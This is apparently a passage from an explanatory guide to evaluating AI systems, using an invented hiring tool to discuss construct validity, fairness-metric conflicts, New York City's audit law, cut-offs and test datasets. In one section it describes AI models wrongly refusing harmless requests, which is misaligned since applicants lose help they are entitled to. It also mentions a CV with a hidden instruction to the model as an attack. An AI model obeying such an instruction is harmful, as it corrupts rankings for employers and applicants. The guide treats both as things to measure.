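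The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An experimental version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers agreed to keep working on a replacement.

In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, one of the tools researchers have since developed to find such problems earlier. Its developers tried it on the same choice between costs and chronic conditions, using 1,024 patients, 3% of their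 data. A tool like this can compare candidate targets, but someone must first think of the better target.

Obermeyer and colleagues warn that hiring algorithms have a similar weakness when they predict past employment decisions or supervisors' ratings. The warning also applies to using past interview invitations as a proxy for suitability.

### Four kinds of evidence

Construct validity depends on evidence from several directions. The table sets out four kinds and what each would mean for a benchmark.

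| Kind of validity | Question | Evidence for the benchmark | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the important parts of the construct and nothing else? | Experts and affected people compare the items with the definition and find no serious gap. | An important part is missing, or the items require an unrelated skill. |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with an outcome outside the test that matters? | Systems with higher scores make fewer mistakes in real use. | The scores don't predict mistakes, or predict them for only some groups. |
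| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of the same construct? | A test with different items and a different format ranks systems similarly. | The two rankings have little in common. |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other constructs? | A bias test and a reasoning test rank systems differently. | The two rankings are almost the same. |

Authors use different terms. Wallach and colleagues use "predictive validity" for much of what others call criterion validity. They also count the consequences of measuring as part of validity, which would cover a provider that improves its ratio by ranking men lower.

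Suppose the invented provider builds a benchmark of past applications to test how well systems find suitable people. To check content validity, the provider could ask recruiters and former applicants whether the set includes career changers and people with foreign qualifications. To check convergent validity, it could see whether the applicants its judges call suitable also do well on a short work-sample test. To check discriminant validity, it could see whether the judges simply preferred longer CVs.

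In hiring, criterion evidence is the hardest kind of evidence to get, because the employer sees job performance only for the people it hires, and managers' ratings may be biased. Evaluators should also examine criterion evidence separately for each group, as the health algorithm shows. Cost and illness are highly correlated across all patients, so an overall correlation would have made cost look like a good proxy.

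Disagreement between two measures is harder to interpret than the table suggests. If the judges and the work-sample test disagree, either could be wrong, or both could be defensible because they define suitability differently.

### What benchmark creators report

Most evidence of this kind is missing for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed benchmarks published at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. A keyword search reduced 46,114 articles to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers selected and assessed the final 445.

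Of these articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten started from a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

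The review also shows how irrelevant skills affect scores. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 21.1% required answers in a structured data format such as JSON, which some models have trouble producing. A model could understand an application perfectly and still lose marks for a misplaced bracket. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately or letting the model try again. They also describe a problem with reusing a school mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model handles large ones.

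These figures are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who assessed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately. The review also counted any evidence an article offered, even a mere statement that the tasks were realistic, so the share of benchmarks with good evidence is probably below 53.4%.

### Comparing benchmarks with one another

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety topics such as bias. They dropped eight because of formatting problems or scores that barely separated the models. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models. If the labels are meaningful, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark.

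Safety benchmarks often failed the convergent part of this test. Correlations between benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal (declining harmful requests), were frequently close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks did correlate with one another, but correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were about as strong as those within each label.

A test's format also affected the rankings, sometimes more than its subject did. The gender bias rankings on BBQ, a bias benchmark, were closer to BBQ's racial bias rankings than to another benchmark's gender bias rankings. In a statistical model of all the pairs of tests used to study format, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

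Desai and colleagues found a further problem with BBQ's accuracy score, which correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question illustrates a possible reason. The model is given the information that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Companies often report this score as their only bias result when they release a model. If the invented provider advertised a high score, the employer would learn more about the model's reasoning than about its treatment of women.

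The safety benchmarks could still be sound despite their weak agreement, because bias may be several different things, and a model can show one without another. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a strong model's scores on every capability test and make reasoning and knowledge look more alike than they are. But their method did clearly separate the benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal, as it should. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two benchmarks ranked models in roughly opposite orders.

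One of the authors of the conference review has tried to deal with general ability in a statistical model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of tasks, from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. In simplified form, the model has two parts:

- score = (weight × capability) + measurement error
- capability = (effect of size × logarithm of the model's size) + remainder

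The first part separates a score from the ability behind it. The second accounts for larger models tending to do better at everything. The full version estimates five capabilities at once and uses a curved relationship, because scores level off as they approach 100%.

The results are promising but modest. In a standard analysis without these changes, a single factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it partly tracked model size. In the new model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. A version with the curve but without model size gave almost the same split, so the curve seems to account for most of the change. Including size improved the two measures of fit that penalise complexity and slightly worsened the others. When Kearns withheld each group of tasks in turn and predicted its scores, the average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference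 was not statistically significant.

Such a model finds factors that sets of scores have in common, but someone still has to examine the tasks to work out what each factor represents. A factor could be reasoning, but it could also be skill at multiple-choice questions, since all 19 groups used that format.

### Looking at single items

An average score omits the information needed for that examination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score, wherever law and ethics allow. The paper's accompanying archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

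They used it to examine bAbI Task 15, an old test of basic deduction. A typical item says which animals fear which others, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what she is afraid of. If the test measured only deduction, it shouldn't matter which animal is the answer. But when the researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, items with the same answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models' scores therefore partly reflected a tendency to name certain animals, which an overall percentage would not have revealed.

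Item-level data can also expose faulty questions. If strong models get an item wrong more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong or the wording ambiguous. In the invented example, the ratio of 0.80 showed that something was wrong, but the provider had to look at which individual women the system had ranked low to find the rule on employment gaps.

The two main objections to publication are contamination and extra work. According to the proposal, developers can limit contamination by filtering out items they know about, and evaluators can limit it by delaying publication or restricting access. Filtering depends on developers' good faith, so restricting access is safer for tests that matter. Every evaluation already produces the responses, so most of the extra work is converting and checking them. The provider in the invented example couldn't publish real job applications, but it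 could give the employer a record of how its system ranked the employer's own past applicants.

### Joining results together

Combining valid measurements can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a benchmark shows that the invented system picks the better of two applications 95% of the time, and in a separate exercise, recruiters notice 90% of the ranking mistakes in a list of ten. Multiplying the two error rates gives 0.5%, but that figure is meaningless as an estimate of how often mistakes get through in practice. Recruiters in the exercise read all ten applications, while in real work they never open those at the bottom of a long list.

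Reynolds (2026) analyses this kind of mistake in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Before combining two results, an evaluator should check that the second study starts from what the first one established, by comparing the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In the hiring example, the conditions and the outcome don't match.

A second failure can occur even when everything matches. Suppose lawyers reviewing AI-written drafts catch 90% of defects overall. Systems with low benchmark scores mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can spot, while systems with high scores mostly omit important cases, which reviewers can't see from the draft alone. The 90% average then overstates the share of defects that reviewers catch from high-scoring systems. To predict how many defects will remain after review, the evaluator needs a separate catch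 rate for each kind of system.

Reynolds accepts that existing validity theory can accommodate these points. The checklist is useful in practice because separate organisations usually run the studies and nobody is responsible for connecting them. The employer can often avoid the problem by measuring how many suitable women its own recruiters invite when they use the system. It then doesn't need the provider's benchmark to support a conclusion about its own hiring, though the benchmark would still help it choose which systems to try.

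### How much validation is enough

Fully validating every test would be slow and expensive. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on advanced AI chips to compare their benchmarks. Evidence about performance in a job might take a year to collect, and the provider could replace its model in that time. If evaluators had to wait for all four kinds of evidence, the hypothetical employer would have to choose a system without any test results, which would be worse than using an imperfect test carefully. Some researchers also say that current evaluations, though flawed, more or less work.

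The usual reply is that the evidence should match the claim. Wallach and colleagues want a higher standard for high-stakes uses, and Reynolds draws on a principle from educational testing that more ambitious interpretations need more support. The invented provider only has to count correctly to report the ratio of 0.92 from its repeat test. To say that suitable women and men have similar access to recruiters, it also needs evidence that its judges recognised suitability equally well in both groups. To call the system fair, it has to consider other groups, other employers and the recruiters' decisions.

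This answers the objection for evaluators who are willing to make narrow claims. But Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough, and a provider could use "proportionate" as an excuse to do almost nothing. That excuse is weak in hiring, which the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Some of the most useful checks also take little effort. Within a week, the provider could probably write down its definition, show it to a few former applicants, read fifty test items and check whether scores correlate with CV length. It could include the results in the explanation of its metrics that the Act requires.

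### Who defines the construct

Better validation would not change who chooses what to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that doing well on prominent benchmarks brings prestige, citations and trust, and that these rewards increasingly go to rich, industry-funded laboratories. Smaller laboratories then have to compete on tests they had little part in designing. Kraft and others had earlier examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. Several contained too many questions about men and Western places.

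Companies can also influence the tests of their own products. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and how OpenAI and the organisation that built it kept the partnership quiet until OpenAI announced a model with a record score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Outsiders couldn't weigh the conflict of interest because they didn't know about it, though none of this shows that the score was wrong.

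Branford and Kraft describe the results as a form of structural injustice, which people can cause together through ordinary practices without intending harm. They go too far when they say that many highly visible benchmarks only mislead the public and shut people out. The capability benchmarks that Desai and colleagues tested ranked models consistently, so they measure something real even if their labels are doubtful. But Branford and Kraft do identify a gap in the case for validation, because a benchmark can be an excellent measure of a construct that matters mainly to the people who paid for the benchmark.

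In the invented example, the employer and the provider define suitability, while applicants bear most of the harm. A written definition would at least let former applicants ask why the plan compares only women and men, or whether five years of part-time work really counts as five years. They could ask before anyone has built the test, when changes are still easy, but the framework doesn't oblige the employer to listen.

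## Choosing metrics and setting thresholds

Once the employer in the invented example has defined suitability, it must decide how to count the system's mistakes and how many to accept. A larger test, with new invented figures, shows how much these decisions matter. Of 10,000 applicants, 1,000 are suitable. The system selects 1,700 people by placing them in the part of the list that recruiters read, and 800 of those people are suitable.

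### One result, four scores

| | Selected | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 800 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives) |
| Unsuitable | 900 (false positives) | 8,100 (true negatives) |

Four common metrics come from this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (800 + 8,100) / 10,000 = 89%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of suitable applicants that the system selects: 800 / 1,000 = 80%.
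- The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants that it selects: 900 / 9,000 = 10%.
- Precision is the share of selected applicants who are suitable: 800 / 1,700 = 47%.

All four figures are correct. The provider could advertise the 89%, while a recruiter would notice that more than half the applications on her screen are unsuitable.

Accuracy is the least useful of the four here, since a system that rejected everyone would score 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this and gives the real system 85%, but it also involves a value judgement. Because there are nine unsuitable applicants for every suitable one, missing one suitable person lowers the score as much as wrongly selecting nine unsuitable people. The employer may be happy with that weighting, but it should know that using balanced accuracy means accepting it.

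### Why fairness metrics conflict

Suppose the applicants belong to two groups, and the system makes errors at the same rates in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Suitable | 720 (12%) | 280 (7%) |
| Suitable and selected | 576 | 224 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 528 | 372 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 18.4% | 14.9% |
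| Precision | 52% | 38% |

Whether the system looks fair depends on the row. Suitable applicants have the same chance of selection in either group, so the ratio in the measurement plan, which counts only suitable applicants, is exactly 1. Among all applicants, however, group B's selection rate is 0.81 times group A's. The difference in precision could also matter, because a recruiter who finds that 62% of the group B applicants on her list are unsuitable, against 48% for group A, may start to skip group B.

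The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of each group that is suitable. Group B has fewer suitable people for the system to find and proportionally more unsuitable people for it to select by mistake. The relationship is exact. Wrong selections are the false positive rate times the number of unsuitable people, and right selections are sensitivity times the number of suitable people. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives, for a base rate p:

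false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

If two groups have different values of p, they can't have the same precision, sensitivity and false positive rate all at once, unless the system produces no false positives or selects no suitable people. Improving one metric can therefore make another worse. To raise precision in group B to group A's 52%, the provider would have to cut the number of unsuitable people it selects from group B from 372 to about 205. Even if it still selected every suitable person it selects now, group B's selection rate would drop to 10.7%, and the ratio between the two groups' selection rates would fall from 0.81 to 0.58.

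This equation comes from a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both could be right. In the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants had reoffended. If precision and sensitivity were equal for both groups, the equation would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider because the tool also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders high-risk.

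*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, before they are turned into decisions. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 20% of the people in each group with a score of 20% turn out to be suitable. The second is that suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unsuitable people have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups' base rates are equal or the system predicts perfectly.

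Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, p. If suitable people average a score of x and unsuitable people average y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless the system is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). In the invented example, if suitable people in both groups averaged 50%, unsuitable people would have to average 6.8% in group A and 3.8% in group B.

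A system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that this result applies to any method of producing the scores, so replacing the software with recruiters would not remove the conflict.

An employer therefore has to decide which inequality matters most, and the best guide is the harm it is trying to prevent. The plan is meant to prevent suitable people's applications from going unread, so sensitivity is the natural choice. But measuring sensitivity depends on judging suitability correctly. Suppose the true base rate in group B is also 12%, and the judges failed to recognise 200 of its 480 suitable people. If the system selected those 200 at the same 10% rate as other people the judges called unsuitable, its true sensitivity in group B would be about 51%, but the measured figure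 would still be 80%.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 sets the metric for employers that use automated hiring tools. Rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, DCWP (2023), require an auditor to calculate the selection rate for each sex category, each race or ethnicity category, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group rate to get the impact ratio. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

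Employers have to publish the ratios but don't have to reach any particular value. Readers usually compare them with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a disparity worth investigating. The invented system would pass with a ratio of 0.81, but it would have fallen below 0.8 if it had selected eight fewer people from group B.

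The impact ratio has two advantages. An employer can't replace it with a more flattering metric, and an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants were suitable, so biased judgements of suitability don't distort it. But it depends on who applies. If another 1,000 unsuitable people from group B applied and the system selected 10% of them, the ratio would fall to 0.76 without the system treating anyone differently.

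For tools that score candidates, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This suits the invented system badly because its recruiters read only the top 17% of the list. Suppose 51% of group A and 48.5% of group B scored above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 0.95, close to parity, but the ratio of the groups' rates of reaching the top 17% would still be 0.81.

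For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure makes low ratios seem more common than they are, because an audit contains many ratios, some for very small groups. In an earlier collection of 13 reports, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so a plan like the invented one, which compares only women and men, would have missed them.

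The missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They considered that unlikely, but even when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28%.

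Fixing the metric also left auditors with considerable discretion. They disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison, so 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the highest rate is the divisor. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. When real data are too scarce, they may use test data, and one audit relied on scores from a random number generator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

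For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that should tell applicants about the software. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. The invented employer could argue that it needs no audit because its recruiters make the decisions, while another employer with identical software might need one. Some employers may also have commissioned an audit and chosen not to post it, so the published ratios probably look better than those of hiring tools in general.

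Enforcement has been weak. New York's state comptroller reviewed it in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. In 32 published audits, city staff had found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about such tools never reached the department. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement from a department with a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division.

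The law did let outsiders find these faults, which they couldn't have done if every employer had chosen its own metric. To learn whether a particular employer's hiring is fair, they would also need that employer's data and a reliable way to tell which employers the law covers.

### Choosing a cut-off from the cost of errors

The invented system gives each applicant a probability of being suitable, and someone has to decide how high the probability must be for selection. Let C<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of selecting an unsuitable person (a false positive) and C<sub>FN</sub> the cost of missing a suitable one (a false negative). For an applicant with probability p:

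- selecting her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub>
- rejecting her has an expected cost of p × C<sub>FN</sub>

Selection has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub> is less than p × C<sub>FN</sub>, which means selecting when p is greater than C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>).

If both errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If missing a suitable applicant is nine times as bad as making a recruiter read an unsuitable application, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The table compares three possible cut-offs for the invented system, counting each unsuitable person selected as 1 unit and each suitable person missed as 9. The middle row shows the results so far.

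| Cut-off | Suitable people selected | Unsuitable people selected | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 200 | 93% | 50% | 71% | 4,700 |
| Middle | 800 | 900 | 89% | 80% | 47% | 2,700 |
| Lenient | 900 | 2,400 | 75% | 90% | 27% | 3,300 |

An employer that chose the cut-off with the highest accuracy would pick the strict one and miss half the suitable applicants. If missing a suitable applicant is counted as nine times as bad as letting an unsuitable one through, the middle cut-off is best, and if it is counted as twenty times as bad, the lenient one would be.

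Agreeing on the costs is harder than doing the arithmetic. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly flagging someone who doesn't. Under the rule, those figures give cut-offs of about 28% and 6%, so a defendant with a 15% chance of reoffending would be low-risk under the first and high-risk under the second. In hiring, the two costs also fall on different people. The employer pays for the recruiter's time, while a suitable applicant whom the system misses bears most of the loss. An employer that counted only its own costs might set C<sub>FN</sub> very low, especially if it had plenty of other good candidates.

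Recruiters may also run out of time before they reach the cut-off. If they can read only 1,700 applications and the last one has a 20% chance of being suitable, the employer is acting as if missing a suitable applicant were only four times as bad as reading an unsuitable application. If it believes missing one is nine times as bad, it should find time to also read the applications with a 10% to 20% chance of being suitable.

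The rule works only if the probabilities are right, so they need to be calibrated. Suppose the system gives some applicants a 20% chance of being suitable, but only 8% of them are. With a 10% cut-off, it would select them all, though the true figure would put them below the cut-off. This can happen even when the system ranks applicants well. To check calibration, a tester groups applicants by score and compares each group's average score with the share who turned out to be suitable. The tester should do this separately for men and women, or for groups A and B, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the results are combined.

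Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful or fair. If the predicted outcome occurs for 12% of group A and 7% of group B, a system that gave everyone their group's rate would be perfectly calibrated within both groups. With a cut-off of 10%, it would select everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

People often use the word "threshold" for both this cut-off, which sorts applicants, and the acceptance threshold, which is the level a system must reach to pass its test. If the two are confused, a provider can pass the test simply by changing the cut-off. For example, if the employer required a sensitivity of at least 85%, the system would fail at the middle cut-off and pass at the lenient one, even though it would be no better at telling suitable people from unsuitable ones. The plan should therefore fix the cut-off before the final test and set limits on both kinds of error. Employers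 often set their own cut-offs, as Gerchick and colleagues note, and an employer that changes the cut-off after the test can't rely on the old results.

### Attacks and refusals in generative systems

A system that writes text can also err in two opposite ways, by producing something harmful or by refusing a harmless request. Testers often measure the first with an attack success rate, the share of attempts to provoke forbidden behaviour that succeed. In the invented hiring system, an attack could be a CV containing a hidden instruction to the model. It would succeed if the CV reached the part of the list that recruiters read and the same CV without the instruction did not.

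The attack success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds 5% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker with 20 tries will get through at least once in 64% of cases. The employer can learn very little from a report that gives the rate without the number of tries.

The compliance rate is the percentage of prompts that a model complies with. If testers classify every response as either compliance or refusal, the refusal rate is the remaining percentage, though they need a rule for answers that help only partly. Whether a given rate is good or bad depends on what the prompts asked for.

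Imagine that the provider adds an assistant that answers applicants' questions. Testers send it 200 harmful requests, such as attempts to see other people's applications, and 800 harmless ones. They compare two models:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 190 of 200 (95%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Model Y | 180 of 200 (90%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |

A safety report that covered only harmful requests would favour X, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. This is the same mistake as praising the accuracy of a system that rejects every applicant. The share of harmful requests refused is the sensitivity, and the share of harmless requests refused is the false positive rate, so testers need both. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which suggests that the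 trade-off is common.

The share of harmful requests in real use matters too. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 requests X would comply with about 5 harmful ones and Y with about 10. To prevent those 5 additional failures, X would wrongly refuse about 28,000 more questions from applicants than Y would. That could be justified if each failure exposed thousands of personal files, but probably not if it revealed one job title.

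The harmless test requests should resemble the harmful ones, since a model is unlikely to refuse a question about office hours. "How do I delete my application?" is a better test because it is close to a request to delete someone else's. Testers should also check which users are wrongly refused. A model that avoided medical subjects might refuse to explain how a disabled applicant can ask for extra time in an interview, and a low overall rate of wrong refusals could hide this.

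### NIST's catalogue of metrics

An employer can look for ready-made metrics in the online catalogue in NIST's Metrology Center. Its entries are either metrics, which produce a number, or measurement methods, which include benchmarks and forms of adversarial testing. Each entry has a short definition and references, and many link to software tools. Labels show which characteristics of trustworthy AI the entry concerns, which stages of a system's life it suits, and what kind of evaluation it mainly serves. For example, an employer could start from "fair" in the risk management framework and find conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who share a relevant feature. The invented plan tests for this equality, with suitability as the shared feature.

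NIST states that listing an item in its catalogue is not an endorsement, a validation or a judgement that the item suits any purpose. The catalogue includes, for example, CrowS-Pairs, one of the stereotyping benchmarks that Wallach and colleagues criticised. Anyone with a free GitHub account can propose an entry in about half an hour, and reviewers discuss it in public before NIST considers publishing it.

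Users also have to read the definitions, because a familiar name may not mean what they expect. The catalogue has two entries called "attack success rate". One is the percentage of adversarial inputs that a system misclassifies, and the other is the fraction of cases in which an attacker correctly links a person to an identity or sensitive attribute. Neither quite fits the hidden instruction in a CV. Another entry, Cohen's d, measures the difference between two groups' averages and comes with values for small, medium and large differences (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8). These values describe the size of a difference but don't show whether it is tolerable in hiring, so an employer can't set its acceptance threshold from them alone.

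### Four value choices behind an accuracy figure

A provider that reports a single accuracy figure has already made several judgements about which errors matter. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a paper on the EU AI Act's accuracy requirement, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices behind any such figure: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. They use the example of software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

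One such app claimed 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that always answering "no" could score about as well. The choice of metric also determines how much a missed cancer counts compared with sending a healthy person to a specialist. Developers can multiply the penalty for one error by a factor, as in the cost rule, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note an ethical objection that any such factor assumes one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. The objection is reasonable, but a hospital that doesn't name a factor still makes this trade-off, because wherever it sets the cut-off, it will miss some cancers to spare other people an examination. An inspector can work out roughly how many avoided examinations the hospital has treated as worth one missed cancer.

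The second choice, balancing the metrics, often means merging them into one score. The popular F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a kind of average that is low if either is low. The invented system scores 0.59. A rival system that selects 470 suitable people and 116 unsuitable ones also scores 0.59, but it misses 530 suitable applicants instead of 200. An employer that saw only the F1 scores would have no reason to prefer either system.

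A more general version of the score has a setting, β, that changes the weight of sensitivity. With β at 2, the invented system scores 0.70 and the rival 0.51. However, the weight doesn't change in proportion to β, so a judgement such as "nine times as bad" is hard to turn into a setting, and an inspector would find it just as hard to work backwards from the score. A weighted sum would be easier to interpret. Reporting the metrics separately is clearer still, though the employer then needs a threshold for each.

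Other merged scores lose different information. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen suitable applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. It summarises performance at every cut-off, including many the employer would never use. Merging groups can be worse than merging metrics. The invented system's overall sensitivity would still be 80% if it found 90% of the suitable people in group A and only 54% of those in group B.

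The third choice, how to measure, includes deciding which people the test data represent. A developer can match the population's mix of sexes, ethnic groups and ages separately and still have too few Black women to measure errors among them. If some pictures from a patient are in the training data and others are in the test data, the score may not show how well the software handles new patients.

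Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform metrics and thresholds can't work for all the uses the Act covers, and that providers should choose them deliberately and document their choices. They are right about the full range of uses, from hiring to medical devices, but their argument is weaker within a single use. New York has shown that a city can prescribe a metric for hiring, although auditors applied it inconsistently. Documentation also helps only if someone reads it critically.

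### Ways to set the acceptance threshold

The fourth choice is the acceptance threshold, and different sensible methods of setting it can give opposite answers. Suppose the employer's recruiters, working by hand, currently select 700 of the 1,000 suitable applicants, along with 1,000 unsuitable ones. In a careful test without time pressure, the best recruiter finds 88% of the suitable applicants. These figures and the limits in the table are invented.

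| Basis for the threshold | Requirement | Result for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | Find at least 70% of suitable applicants | Passes with 80% |
| Human performance | Match the best recruiter's 88% | Fails |
| Cost | Cost no more than present screening (3,700 units at nine to one) | Passes with 2,700 |
| Tolerable harm | Miss no more than 150 suitable applicants | Fails with 200 |

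When an AI system replaces an existing practice, that practice is usually the fairest comparison because it shows what would happen without the system. But a threshold based on it can make existing faults permanent. If recruiters already pass over suitable women, for example, a system that does the same will meet the threshold.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system held to human performance should match the average person or the best, and whether it should do so on one metric or all of them. They answer that it depends on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while software that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer might be useful even if it performs less well. The invented system is closer to replacing the recruiter for applicants at the bottom of the list, since no recruiter reads their applications.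 But requiring it to match the best recruiter would be too strict if that recruiter could not read all 10,000 applications with equal care.

A threshold based on cost accounts for both kinds of error, so it can show that a system that makes more errors of one kind is still better overall. However, it does not protect any particular group, because the total of 2,700 units would be the same if all 200 missed applicants came from group B.

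An employer that starts from tolerable harm has to state how many people it is prepared to fail. This is often the only method available when a system does something new and there is nothing to compare it with. In this case, however, a strict limit of 150 would lead the employer to reject the system and keep a process that misses 300. A strict limit makes more sense when the organisation could choose not to do the activity, but an employer can't stop hiring.

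For a replacement like this one, the employer could require that, in every group, the system find at least as large a share of suitable people as its recruiters do. It could also set a separate minimum for the ratio between groups, and keep the limit of 150 as a target for the next version. The minimum ratio should not be based on existing practice, because the recruiters may fall short of it. If they do, the employer has to change how it hires whether or not it buys the system.

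## Choosing and building test datasets

A limit on missed applicants protects nobody if the applications in the test are unlike those the employer receives, or if the test's answer key is wrong. The invented provider will probably offer results on a dataset that already exists. The employer can check that dataset in six steps:

1. Define the people, documents and conditions the system will meet in use.
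2. Compare the dataset's coverage with them, including languages and groups.
3. Find out who labelled the items, and check a sample of the labels.
4. Look for signs that the model has already seen the items.
5. Check that good systems don't all get nearly the same score.
6. Read the licence and documentation, and find out whether anyone maintains the dataset.

This order saves work, because there is no need to check a dataset for leaked answers if it covers the wrong people. The employer then adopts the dataset, adapts it or builds its own.

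### Who the test has to represent

The population of use is everything the system will process once it is running. For the hypothetical employer, that means applications for all its jobs, in every language and file format it accepts, from both suitable and unsuitable applicants.

Researchers often choose test datasets based on what data they can get. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks. One of these found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Another found that no medical benchmarks covered the tasks clinicians most urgently wanted help with.

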